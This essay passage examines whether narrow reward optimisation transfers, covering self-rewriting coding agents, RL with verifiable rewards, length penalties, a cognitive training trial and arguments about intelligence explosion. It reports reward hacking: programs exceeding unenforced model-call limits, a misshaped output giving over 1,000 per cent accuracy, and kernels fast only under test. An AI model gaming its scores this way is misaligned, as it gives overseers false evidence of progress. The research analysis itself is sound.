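Optimising this reward improved performance on held-out tasks, so the claim that such gains do not transfer is false here, at least among small algorithmic problems. This is partly because GPT-4's prompt for rewriting the improver contained placeholders instead of the parity task, so it had no opportunity to add tricks for parity. It wrote general search methods, such as keeping several good solutions and alternating between refining them and trying something new. These methods are useful for any problem with an automatic score, though the gain on quadratic assignment was only 1.5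 points.

With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop lowered average performance, and only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3 per cent. The starting score was a poor guide to which model could sustain self-improvement, since the original improver scored 65 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 61 per cent with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies such as replacing text at random, with a low probability per line. This did little harm to a short parity program but damaged the improver's longer code.

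Programs could also exploit the reward. When the researchers stated limits on the number of model calls but didn't strictly enforce them, programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the improver selected those programs. In another case, a program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the scoring code reported an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 per cent.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

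*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces its proofs with tests. The system begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. In each round, an agent from a growing archive examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, leaving the language models unchanged. The new agent is then scored on a coding benchmark and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The reward is the share of tasks solved, not the speed of solving them.

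After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs from real software projects, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided selection. It rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, on the full benchmark, which included tasks that had played no part in selection. Some shrinkage of this kind is normal when choosing the best of many candidates, because the winner is often partly lucky.

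The new features included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, replacing a single passage, and making several attempts before choosing the best. These should help in most coding work. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing either the model or the benchmark after selection had finished:

| Test after selection | Original agent | Best discovered agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
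| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Selected on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Selected on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last two rows show that improvement carried over better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 per cent scored by the agent selected on Polyglot. The agent selected on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent selected on SWE-bench. One possible reason is that SWE-bench tasks may require changes to several files, whereas Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch. An agent that can do the former may already have the skills for the latter, but not the reverse.

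Selecting only on Python exercises also had a mixed effect, producing some improvement specific to Python and some that carried over to other languages. Compared with selection on all languages, it slightly raised scores in Python and lowered them in the others. But the resulting agent still did much better in the other languages than the initial agent.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so later agents could get better at the benchmark but could not take over improving the agents. Progress slowed early. This is evidence that the full system had produced a better improver as well as better coders, but it depends on the fact that modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task. Good's argument requires a link between the rewarded task and the design of successors, and in this experiment that link holds almost by construction. The paper calls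 benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient indicators of general AI development".

Even within coding, the highest-scoring agent may not be the best parent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent by the quality of its descendants. Wang's score also ranked a program by what it could lead to.

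In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe another successor, which draws on more than one failure when deciding what to change. An agent can learn from its record on several tasks at once, or from how an agent in another lineage handled the same task. They prove that this reaches better scores faster in a simplified model, but the proof concerns the speed of the search, not its breadth.

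These systems are difficult to compare by their final scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later results of 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, but those systems used different language models. Without the starting agent's score on the same model, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from a better improver.

### Testing the improver on its own

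*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains the limits of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang also led, with the example of an agent rewarded for writing poetry. Becoming a better poet wouldn't necessarily make the agent better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten routine to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In the new system that *Hyperagents* introduces, each agent has one part that does the task and another that rewrites agents, and the rewriting part can change too.

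The team ran it on two tasks together: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During selection, the robot had to walk forward. In the held-out test, it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. Median test scores over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 for the robot. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored a median of zero on both tasks until the researchers rewrote its fixed routine by hand for each one.

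The researchers then tested the improver, the part of an agent that does the rewriting, separately. They froze it, gave it an unfamiliar task (grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems), and let it produce up to 50 new graders. Their measure, imp@50, is the test score of the best new grader minus that of the starting one. By carrying over different parts of agents from the earlier runs, they could see which part mattered.

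| Carried over from earlier runs | Median rise in grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task part only | 0.100 |
| Rewriting part only | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

The transferred agents scored zero on mathematics grading before they made any changes, but that score did not reflect what had transferred, because their rewriting part was far better than the original. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine agents, by contrast, scored 0.590 on paper review, but when the team moved them to mathematics grading, 50 attempts produced a median improvement of zero. Task performance and the ability to improve can therefore increase separately.

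The 0.630 figure probably overstates the second kind of gain. The starting grader scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so an improver that had learned to check formats would have gained a lot from that alone. When the researchers started from a grader that people had built for this purpose, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. In a separate comparison, after 200 rounds of self-improvement, agents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and agents without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience may therefore mainly have saved time. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

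### Rewarding AI research itself

A more direct approach is to reward the work that might produce better AI systems. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling-type puzzle, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version if its average score improves.

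Two rules make the score harder to inflate. The research agent receives only a public score, while the outer loop uses results on private data. Every version also gets the same budget, so none can score higher just by using more computing power. Over eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

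The final agent, AIDE₈₅, matched or beat the production agent on four held-out benchmarks. One of them involved improving the code of a physics-based weather forecasting model, a subject that none of the selection tasks covered. Part of the reason may be that AIDE₈₅ used shorter prompts. The original agent included the full history of its work in most of its prompts, while AIDE₈₅ used a short summary, which made its typical prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts allow more attempts on a fixed budget, whatever the task. This is similar to the uniform speed-up in the earlier four-task example, except that it came from better code instead of a faster computer.

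However, the held-out results did not always rise with the reward. AIDE₄₇, an earlier version with a lower selection score, did better than AIDE₈₅ on machine-learning competitions and on weather forecasting. The difference could be noise, especially for weather, where the test was a single task with three runs. The later rewrites may also have partly adapted to the selection tasks. In one task, AIDE₈₅ repaired a faulty scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever a single case failed. Some of the rise in the selection score could therefore reflect the repair.

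To test whether the system had become better at improving itself, Srikanth and colleagues put AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent that had previously done the job. Each made three runs of 50 steps. Final scores averaged 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the production agent, but AIDE₄₇ approached its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40. AIDE₄₇ therefore looks twice as good on time-to-solution but no better on final score. The researchers call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. AIDE² has produced an agent that is better at improving other code, but this experiment does not show that the agent is better at improving agents like itself.

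All these systems left the language model unchanged, but in *Import AI 469* Clark describes a system whose model was itself trained. Faraday, from the startup Inherent, is a 27-billion-parameter model that supervises a fixed coding agent, and its developers trained it to reproduce results missing from research papers. The supervising model itself became more capable. With the coding agent, it outperformed two leading commercial models on 73 per cent of machine-learning tasks similar to those in training, and on 60 per cent of tasks from a held-out field, the use of AI in science. An AI judge did the scoring, so both figures depend on its reliability.

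### A model trained for five minutes

Karpathy (2026) released autoresearch, a small project in which an AI agent also changes a model, but not the one that runs the agent. The agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the result has improved. It repeats this process, typically overnight. According to techntrek (2026), a technology blog, the agent can't change the data preparation or the evaluation, or install new packages. The reward is validation bits per byte, a single number that falls as the small model gets better at predicting text it didn't train on.

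The script and the small model it trains improve overnight, but the agent itself doesn't change. The validation text isn't used for training, but it also isn't held out in the sense used here, because the agent uses it to choose which edits to keep. The agent can run up to 12 experiments an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night, and some of the successful edits may suit that particular text by chance. A separate set of text, used only once at the end, would show how many do.

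Autoresearch fixes the training time at five minutes and measures the model's quality, which reverses the usual arrangement. Speed still matters, since a script that processes more text in five minutes will often train a better model. But an edit that helps only after several hours of training will lose to one that gives an early gain. The results also depend on the hardware, because a faster chip does more in five minutes.

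In his announcement, reposted by Garry's List, Karpathy suggests using the project to compare the progress of different agents. It would then test how well each agent makes improvements, because the task would stay the same while the agent changed.

### When the reward is speed

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*, which summarises Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

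Each model produced a faster training program. The difference between the two results is evidence that one underlying model is more capable, at least at this kind of work. It doesn't show that either model improved itself, because the task tests finished models and isn't a step in building the next one. To optimise unfamiliar code, a model has to understand the code, find what slows it down, and avoid breaking it. These skills are useful elsewhere in programming, but the task doesn't test them there, and it doesn't test other abilities.

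The size of the improvement from 3 to 52 also depends on whether one compares speed-up ratios or time saved. Suppose the original code takes 520 seconds. A threefold speed-up reduces this to about 173 seconds, and a 52-fold speed-up reduces it to 10. Mythos Preview then did about 17 times better than Opus 4 by the ratio, but about 1.5 times better by the time saved (510 seconds against 347). Both figures are correct, and the larger one is no better as a measure of intelligence. The ratio also depends on how inefficient the original code was. If experts have already optimised a program, a 52-fold speed-up may be impossible, however capable the model.

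Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. Faster training code shortens one part of that process, but the effect on the whole process has to be measured separately.

Similar tests exist for kernels, the small programs that perform calculations on graphics processors. In KernelBench, an agent must replace a piece of standard code with code that produces the same numerical results in less time. The score is based on measured speed and a correctness check, but a kernel can be fast under test conditions without making the program that uses it any faster.

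Srikanth and colleagues measured how often this happened. Their agents optimised kernels for speed, with each kernel timed on its own. The researchers then inserted the finished kernels into the code that trains three kinds of model, one for text and two for images, to see how much of the gain remained. For the original agent, 55 per cent of the 38 combinations of kernel and training program counted as *reward hacking*, where the measured score improves without a matching improvement in what the designers wanted. In these cases the kernel took less time in the test, but the training program didn't get a matching benefit.

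The rate fell to 39 per cent for AIDE₄₇ and 32 per cent for AIDE₈₅. This transfer is encouraging, because kernels were not among the tasks that guided selection, so the outer loop had not rewarded honest speed-ups on them. The production agent's rate was 39 per cent. With 38 combinations, it differs from AIDE₈₅ by about three cases, too few to say with confidence which agent is more reliable.

A small gain in the full program doesn't mean that a speed-up was false. Suppose one step of training takes 10 seconds, including 1 second spent in a kernel. If a new kernel is ten times faster, the step should take 9.1 seconds, a saving of 9 per cent. If the step still takes 10 seconds, the new kernel has improved the test score without making training faster.

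## Experiments that train on a narrow reward and test other abilities

In most of the experiments on self-rewriting code, the underlying language model did not change. Researchers can also train the model on a narrow reward and then test it on held-out tasks, which the reward does not cover. This is the most direct check on the transfer claim that optimising a narrow reward does not improve performance on held-out tasks.

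The usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where "verifiable" means that a program can check the answers. It repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several different answers to each training problem, typically 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests on the code.
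3. The training program adjusts the model so that the correct answers become more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes each answer's reward, subtracts the mean reward for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model learns only from answers it has produced itself.

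### Quicker solutions or more solvable problems

Such training could make solutions quicker to find, or it could bring new problems within reach. To separate the two, researchers let a model try each problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, pass@$k$ averaged over many problems measures coverage, the share of problems a model solves within a limit of $k$ attempts rather than a time limit. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so $p$ also determines its time-to-solution.

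Suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.02, and training raises one to 0.5 and lowers the other to 0.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| After training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training, the model needs an average of 2 attempts to solve problem A instead of 50, and the reward has risen more than twelvefold. But the model can no longer solve problem B at all. The trained model solves more of the problems on average when allowed up to 34 attempts at each, while the original model solves more when allowed 35 or more.

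### Evidence that training sharpens existing ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. For mathematics they used the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts.

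They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on similar problems and on a separate set, MATH500. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
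| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss of coverage came later. Early on, coverage of MATH500 rose by a point. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and three of them finished with coverage of the similar problems 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than the base model's. Longer runs do reduce coverage, but the first few hundred updates don't always do so.

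The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing, since the answer to a competition problem is often a single number that could be guessed over hundreds of attempts. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved and 23 of the 25 the trained model solved. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming results followed the same pattern, and programs are much harder to get right by guessing.

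Two reports agree with them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them within 64 attempts. However, school-level problems are unlikely to be beyond a model's reach. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with this kind of training, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run, but noted that they had not tested other recipes.

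This pattern fits the better order of search described earlier, in which finding some solutions sooner means finding others later.

Yue and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the base model sets an upper bound on what the trained model can do. That depends on the number of attempts allowed because, as they concede, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. The claim that a base model can "already" solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Raising the success rate from one in a million attempts to one in ten would matter a great deal in practice.

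### Problems that become solvable

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. They trained for more steps on a wider variety of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. With a real language model, though, it is hard to know whether a method was absent before training or only rare, because nobody can search everything the model has learned.

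Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this difficulty in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar. The rules replace short strings with single letters. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", for example, then "bae" reduces to "a" in two steps. The initial training data contained only chains of single steps. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens (the units of text a model writes), and rewarded only well-formed answers that ended in the right letter.

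The harder problems took too many single steps to solve within the limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 16 problems at either of the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step, and reused them across problems. Because the researchers knew the grammar, they could confirm that the shortcuts were valid. A second model, trained only to imitate its own successful answers, improved sooner but then levelled off and produced many invalid shortcuts.

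This is strong evidence that rewarding correct answers can produce procedures missing from earlier training. The conditions favoured that outcome, because valid shortcuts existed and 60 per cent of the practice problems were short enough for the model to earn some reward without them. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. After training, it found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

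Counts of newly solved problems in other studies can include problems the model could already solve but had missed by bad luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it made another 256 attempts without any training, more than a fifth of such problems would appear to have become solvable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows how large the effect of luck can be. The researchers picked eight problems that one system had solved at least once in 16 attempts and two others had failed to solve. With 256 attempts, the first system's success rate on them fell from 9.4 to 3.6 per cent.

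Counting both the problems a model gains and those it loses after training helps to separate improvement from luck, since luck alone should produce about as many losses as gains. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model trained to use search tools solved 84 mathematics problems within 64 attempts, the same number as before, with three gained and three lost. On questions that require a comparison, it gained five and lost one, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. *AuXSpec* (2026) has a much clearer result for a model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting version didn't, and lost one. The gap between the two versions would probably shrink with more attempts, since it narrowed from 13.0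 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts.

Gains and losses can also happen in the same run. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a mathematics model learned early in training to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They reason that if a model gets one of eight answers to a problem right, its success rate is probably near 1/8, which makes pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right, almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot meaningfully raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the kinds of answer it already gives most often. On two harder tests, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6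 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing which problems the model learned from. They trained it only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, so they used a version that makes the wrong answers less likely. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's. A refined version of the method raised pass@1 on one olympiad set from 28.5 to 37.1 per cent, with pass@256 unchanged at 78.5 per cent. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 16 of 30 problems to 19. These results suggest that lost coverage depends partly on which training problems developers choose, and is not an inherent effect of the reward.

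The broadest comparison is in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone or on mathematics and code, then sampled 1,024 answers per problem. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@1024, as percentages.

| Test | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 / 90.0 | 33.5 / 83.3 | 44.4 / 86.7 |
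| AIME 2025 | 12.0 / 76.7 | 24.0 / 83.3 | 31.2 / 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 / 63.1 | 25.8 / 63.7 | 31.6 / 60.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 / 34.0 | 9.9 / 51.0 | 11.2 / 67.0 |

Pass@1 rose in every case in this table, while coverage rose in some and fell in others. The changes on the AIME tests are small, given that each test has only 30 problems and one problem counts for 3.3 points. The increase is much larger on BoxNet, a reasoning task where the base model rarely succeeded.

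Cheng and colleagues explain why coverage can rise or fall with a model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours strategies that worked on the practice problems. If a test problem needs one of these and the base model seldom chose it, coverage within a fixed number of attempts goes up. If it needs a strategy that training has suppressed, coverage goes down. Neither case requires a new strategy. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that a model uses 2 per cent of the time will be missing from 16 answers 72 per cent of the time.

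The 2026 results largely refute the claim that this kind of training *cannot* extend what a model can solve. They also support Yue and colleagues on the ordinary case, where a capable model trains on standard mathematics problems and its accuracy rises much more than its coverage, which may fall.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. They first examined more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics, and found that many had improved little in other subjects or had got worse. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. But the models also differed in size, data and design, so this comparison can't show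 whether the training method caused the difference.

In a controlled test, copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, were trained on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement from its own answers, and others learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. The first improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. A copy that imitated long solutions improved on scientific questions but fell from 69.2 to 42.3 per cent on following instructions. Because the copies started out identical, the training caused these changes, apart from chance variation between runs. It is harder to attribute the differences between the copies to the training method alone, because the imitating copies also picked up the larger model's writing style.

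Cheng and colleagues used the same base model and drew their mathematics problems from the same collection. Their results after reinforcement learning were less favourable:

| Test | Huan and colleagues: before | After | Cheng and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 35.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 |
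| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 59.6 |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 29.1 |

The two trained models' planning scores were within a point of each other, but one team reported a gain of 55 points and the other 12, because they got very different scores for the same untrained model. The most likely reason is that they prompted it or read its answers differently. Base models often fail to give answers in the format a test expects, so a model that learns the format can look as if it has learned to plan.

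*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on ordinary mathematics problems kept out of training. The model's score rose from 13 to 65 per cent on MATH-500 and from 83 to 88 per cent on GSM8K. The paper treats GSM8K as the cleaner measure of reasoning because the base model already gave its answers there in the right form. The five-point rise may understate the transfer of reasoning, since GSM8K left less room to improve. But the 52-point rise on MATH-500 can't all be transfer of reasoning, because part of it came from learning the answer format.

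Whether training on mathematics appears to transfer broadly can depend on the choice of tests. The Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics also improved on all four tests of reasoning outside mathematics that Huan and colleagues used. With only those four tests, Cheng and colleagues could have reported broad transfer. They used 14 tests outside mathematics, and the model improved on eight and got worse on six. Its scores fell by 8 points on using tools, 7 on following instructions, and about 8 on each of two safety tests. Gemma-3-12B, given the same training, improved on only four of the 14 tests and got worse on ten. It improved on using tools, where Qwen declined.

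The measured gain also depends on the model's starting point. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) followed models through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Their ability on unfamiliar problems rose and then fell during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning mostly restored what they had lost. A researcher who tested the models only before and after reinforcement learning would have recorded this recovery as transfer.

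Training on other subjects gives equally uneven results. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on logic problems reached about 97 per cent on a logic test, while models trained on mathematics, science or puzzles mostly levelled off near 30 per cent. The order of training also affected science scores. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one trained on science alone, while the reverse order raised the science score by 2.5 points.

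Optimising a reward for correct mathematics can improve programming and answers to science questions, so these experiments refute the general claim that gains from a narrow reward don't transfer to other abilities. They don't support the opposite rule, that better mathematics brings better performance generally. Most of the tests, like the training, use questions whose answers a program can score, so the results provide little evidence about work where success is harder to define.

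### Rewards that penalise long reasoning

The rewards so far ignore how long an answer takes. Developers who want shorter reasoning often add a penalty for length, which makes the reward close to time-to-solution, with tokens in place of seconds. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple form:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

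Here $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem 90 per cent of the time if it writes 6,000 tokens and 50 per cent of the time if it writes 1,000. With $\gamma$ at 0.0001, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for long answers and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for short ones, so training favours the less accurate short answers. With $\gamma$ ten times smaller, the average rewards are about 0.85 and 0.50, so training favours the long answers.

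When all eight answers to an easy problem are correct, GRPO without a length penalty gives each answer a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With the penalty, shorter answers get higher rewards, so the model learns only to be brief. It may then be brief on harder problems as well.

Simple penalties on length tend to reduce accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a penalty on the whole answer shortened reasoning by more than 56 per cent on average, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 3.9 per cent. A fixed penalty for every step severely reduced accuracy on the harder AIME problems. The researchers attribute these losses to the removal of necessary steps along with superfluous ones. Their method, which varies the penalty from step to step, cut the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 with no loss of average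 accuracy.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that, for three Qwen3 models, answer length made little difference on the hardest and easiest questions. It mattered on questions the models solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, where answers of about the usual length for a correct solution did best. This need not conflict with the AIME result. Difficulty here is relative to the model, so a competition problem can fall in the middle group for a strong one. The paper also compares long and short answers from the same model, while a penalty changes the model.

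One remedy is to reduce the penalty on problems the model often fails. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by a power of the model's current success rate on that problem. With a power of 1, a correct answer to a problem the model solves 10 per cent of the time receives a tenth of the full penalty.

The apparent benefit of shorter reasoning also depends on the measure of success. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that as answers get longer, the accuracy of a single answer can level off or fall while the model's most frequent answer is correct on more problems. A length penalty could therefore raise a score based on one attempt and lower one based on a majority vote.

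The accuracy figures for these penalties come from mathematics, so they don't establish what happens on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The grammar experiment offers a hint, because its 256-token limit also put pressure on length and led the model to learn shortcuts that worked on problems longer than any in its training. But under a fixed limit, a shorter solution earns more only if the longer one wouldn't have fitted, whereas a penalty per token rewards every cut, even an unnecessary one.

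### Speed training in older adults

One large randomised trial, the Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly (ACTIVE) study, included speed training for people. It began in 1998 with 2,802 participants aged 65 or over at six sites in the United States. *Incident Instrumental Activities of Daily Living Difficulty in Older Adults* reports that they were randomly assigned to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group that had no contact with the trainers. The main outcome was everyday functioning, not performance on the exercises.

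The training took ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. According to *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors*, the memory group learned techniques for remembering words and texts, the reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series, and the speed group had to find and identify objects on a screen as the displays became more complex and disappeared sooner. A random 39 per cent of those who had completed at least eight sessions were offered refresher sessions about one and three years later.

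The reward in the speed exercises was very similar to time-to-solution. *Does Cognitive Training Reduce Falls across Ten Years?* explains that the score on each task was the shortest display time at which a person got 75 per cent of answers right. Fixing the accuracy kept people from improving their score by answering faster and making more mistakes.

Each group improved at what it had practised. *Educating the Brain to Avoid Dementia*, a 2005 review, describes large immediate gains on the trained skill and cites the trial as an example of such gains failing to generalise. A later review, *Alzheimer’s disease prevention*, reports that the reasoning and speed groups still did better in their own areas after ten years. The three groups had similar amounts of attention, company and encouragement, so if these had caused the improvement, all three should have improved in much the same way.

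Evidence of wider benefits is weaker. After ten years, all three trained groups reported less decline than the control group in daily activities such as managing medicines. Random assignment makes training a likely cause, but participants knew whether they had been trained, and people who expect to benefit may describe their abilities more favourably. Since the benefit appeared in all three groups, it can't be credited to speed training in particular. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), two of whom presented work on the trial, wrote in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or to everyday functioning.

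The most striking result is a 29 per cent lower risk of dementia over ten years in the speed group, reported in *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 50 per cent lower to 0.2 per cent lower (p = 0.049), which only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. A common correction for comparing three kinds of training would require a p-value below about 0.017, so the finding needs support from further data.

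*Overview of the ACTIVE Study at 20 Years* (Willis and Rebok, 2019) lists dementia, years of disability and the cost of health care among the outcomes that a 20-year follow-up aims to measure. These outcomes matter more to the participants than display times do, but they are not measures of general ability, since speed training could protect people from dementia without improving their reasoning.

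## Whether a gain in one ability carries others with it

The experiments on speed training and mathematics training tested whether practice at one thing makes the same person or model better at another. One ability could also lead to others through self-improvement. A system that gets better at building AI systems could build a successor with abilities it lacks, even if training one ability never improved another within a single system. Chalmers allowed for this possibility in 2010, when he restated Good's argument for readers who doubt that general intelligence exists.

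### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers's restatement relies on two capacities, which he calls G and H. (His G is not the g factor of psychology.) A system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have G. H is a capacity that people care about, such as doing science, and a large enough rise in G always brings a rise in H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, both capacities will explode, unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible G and some specific reasoning ability as a possible H.

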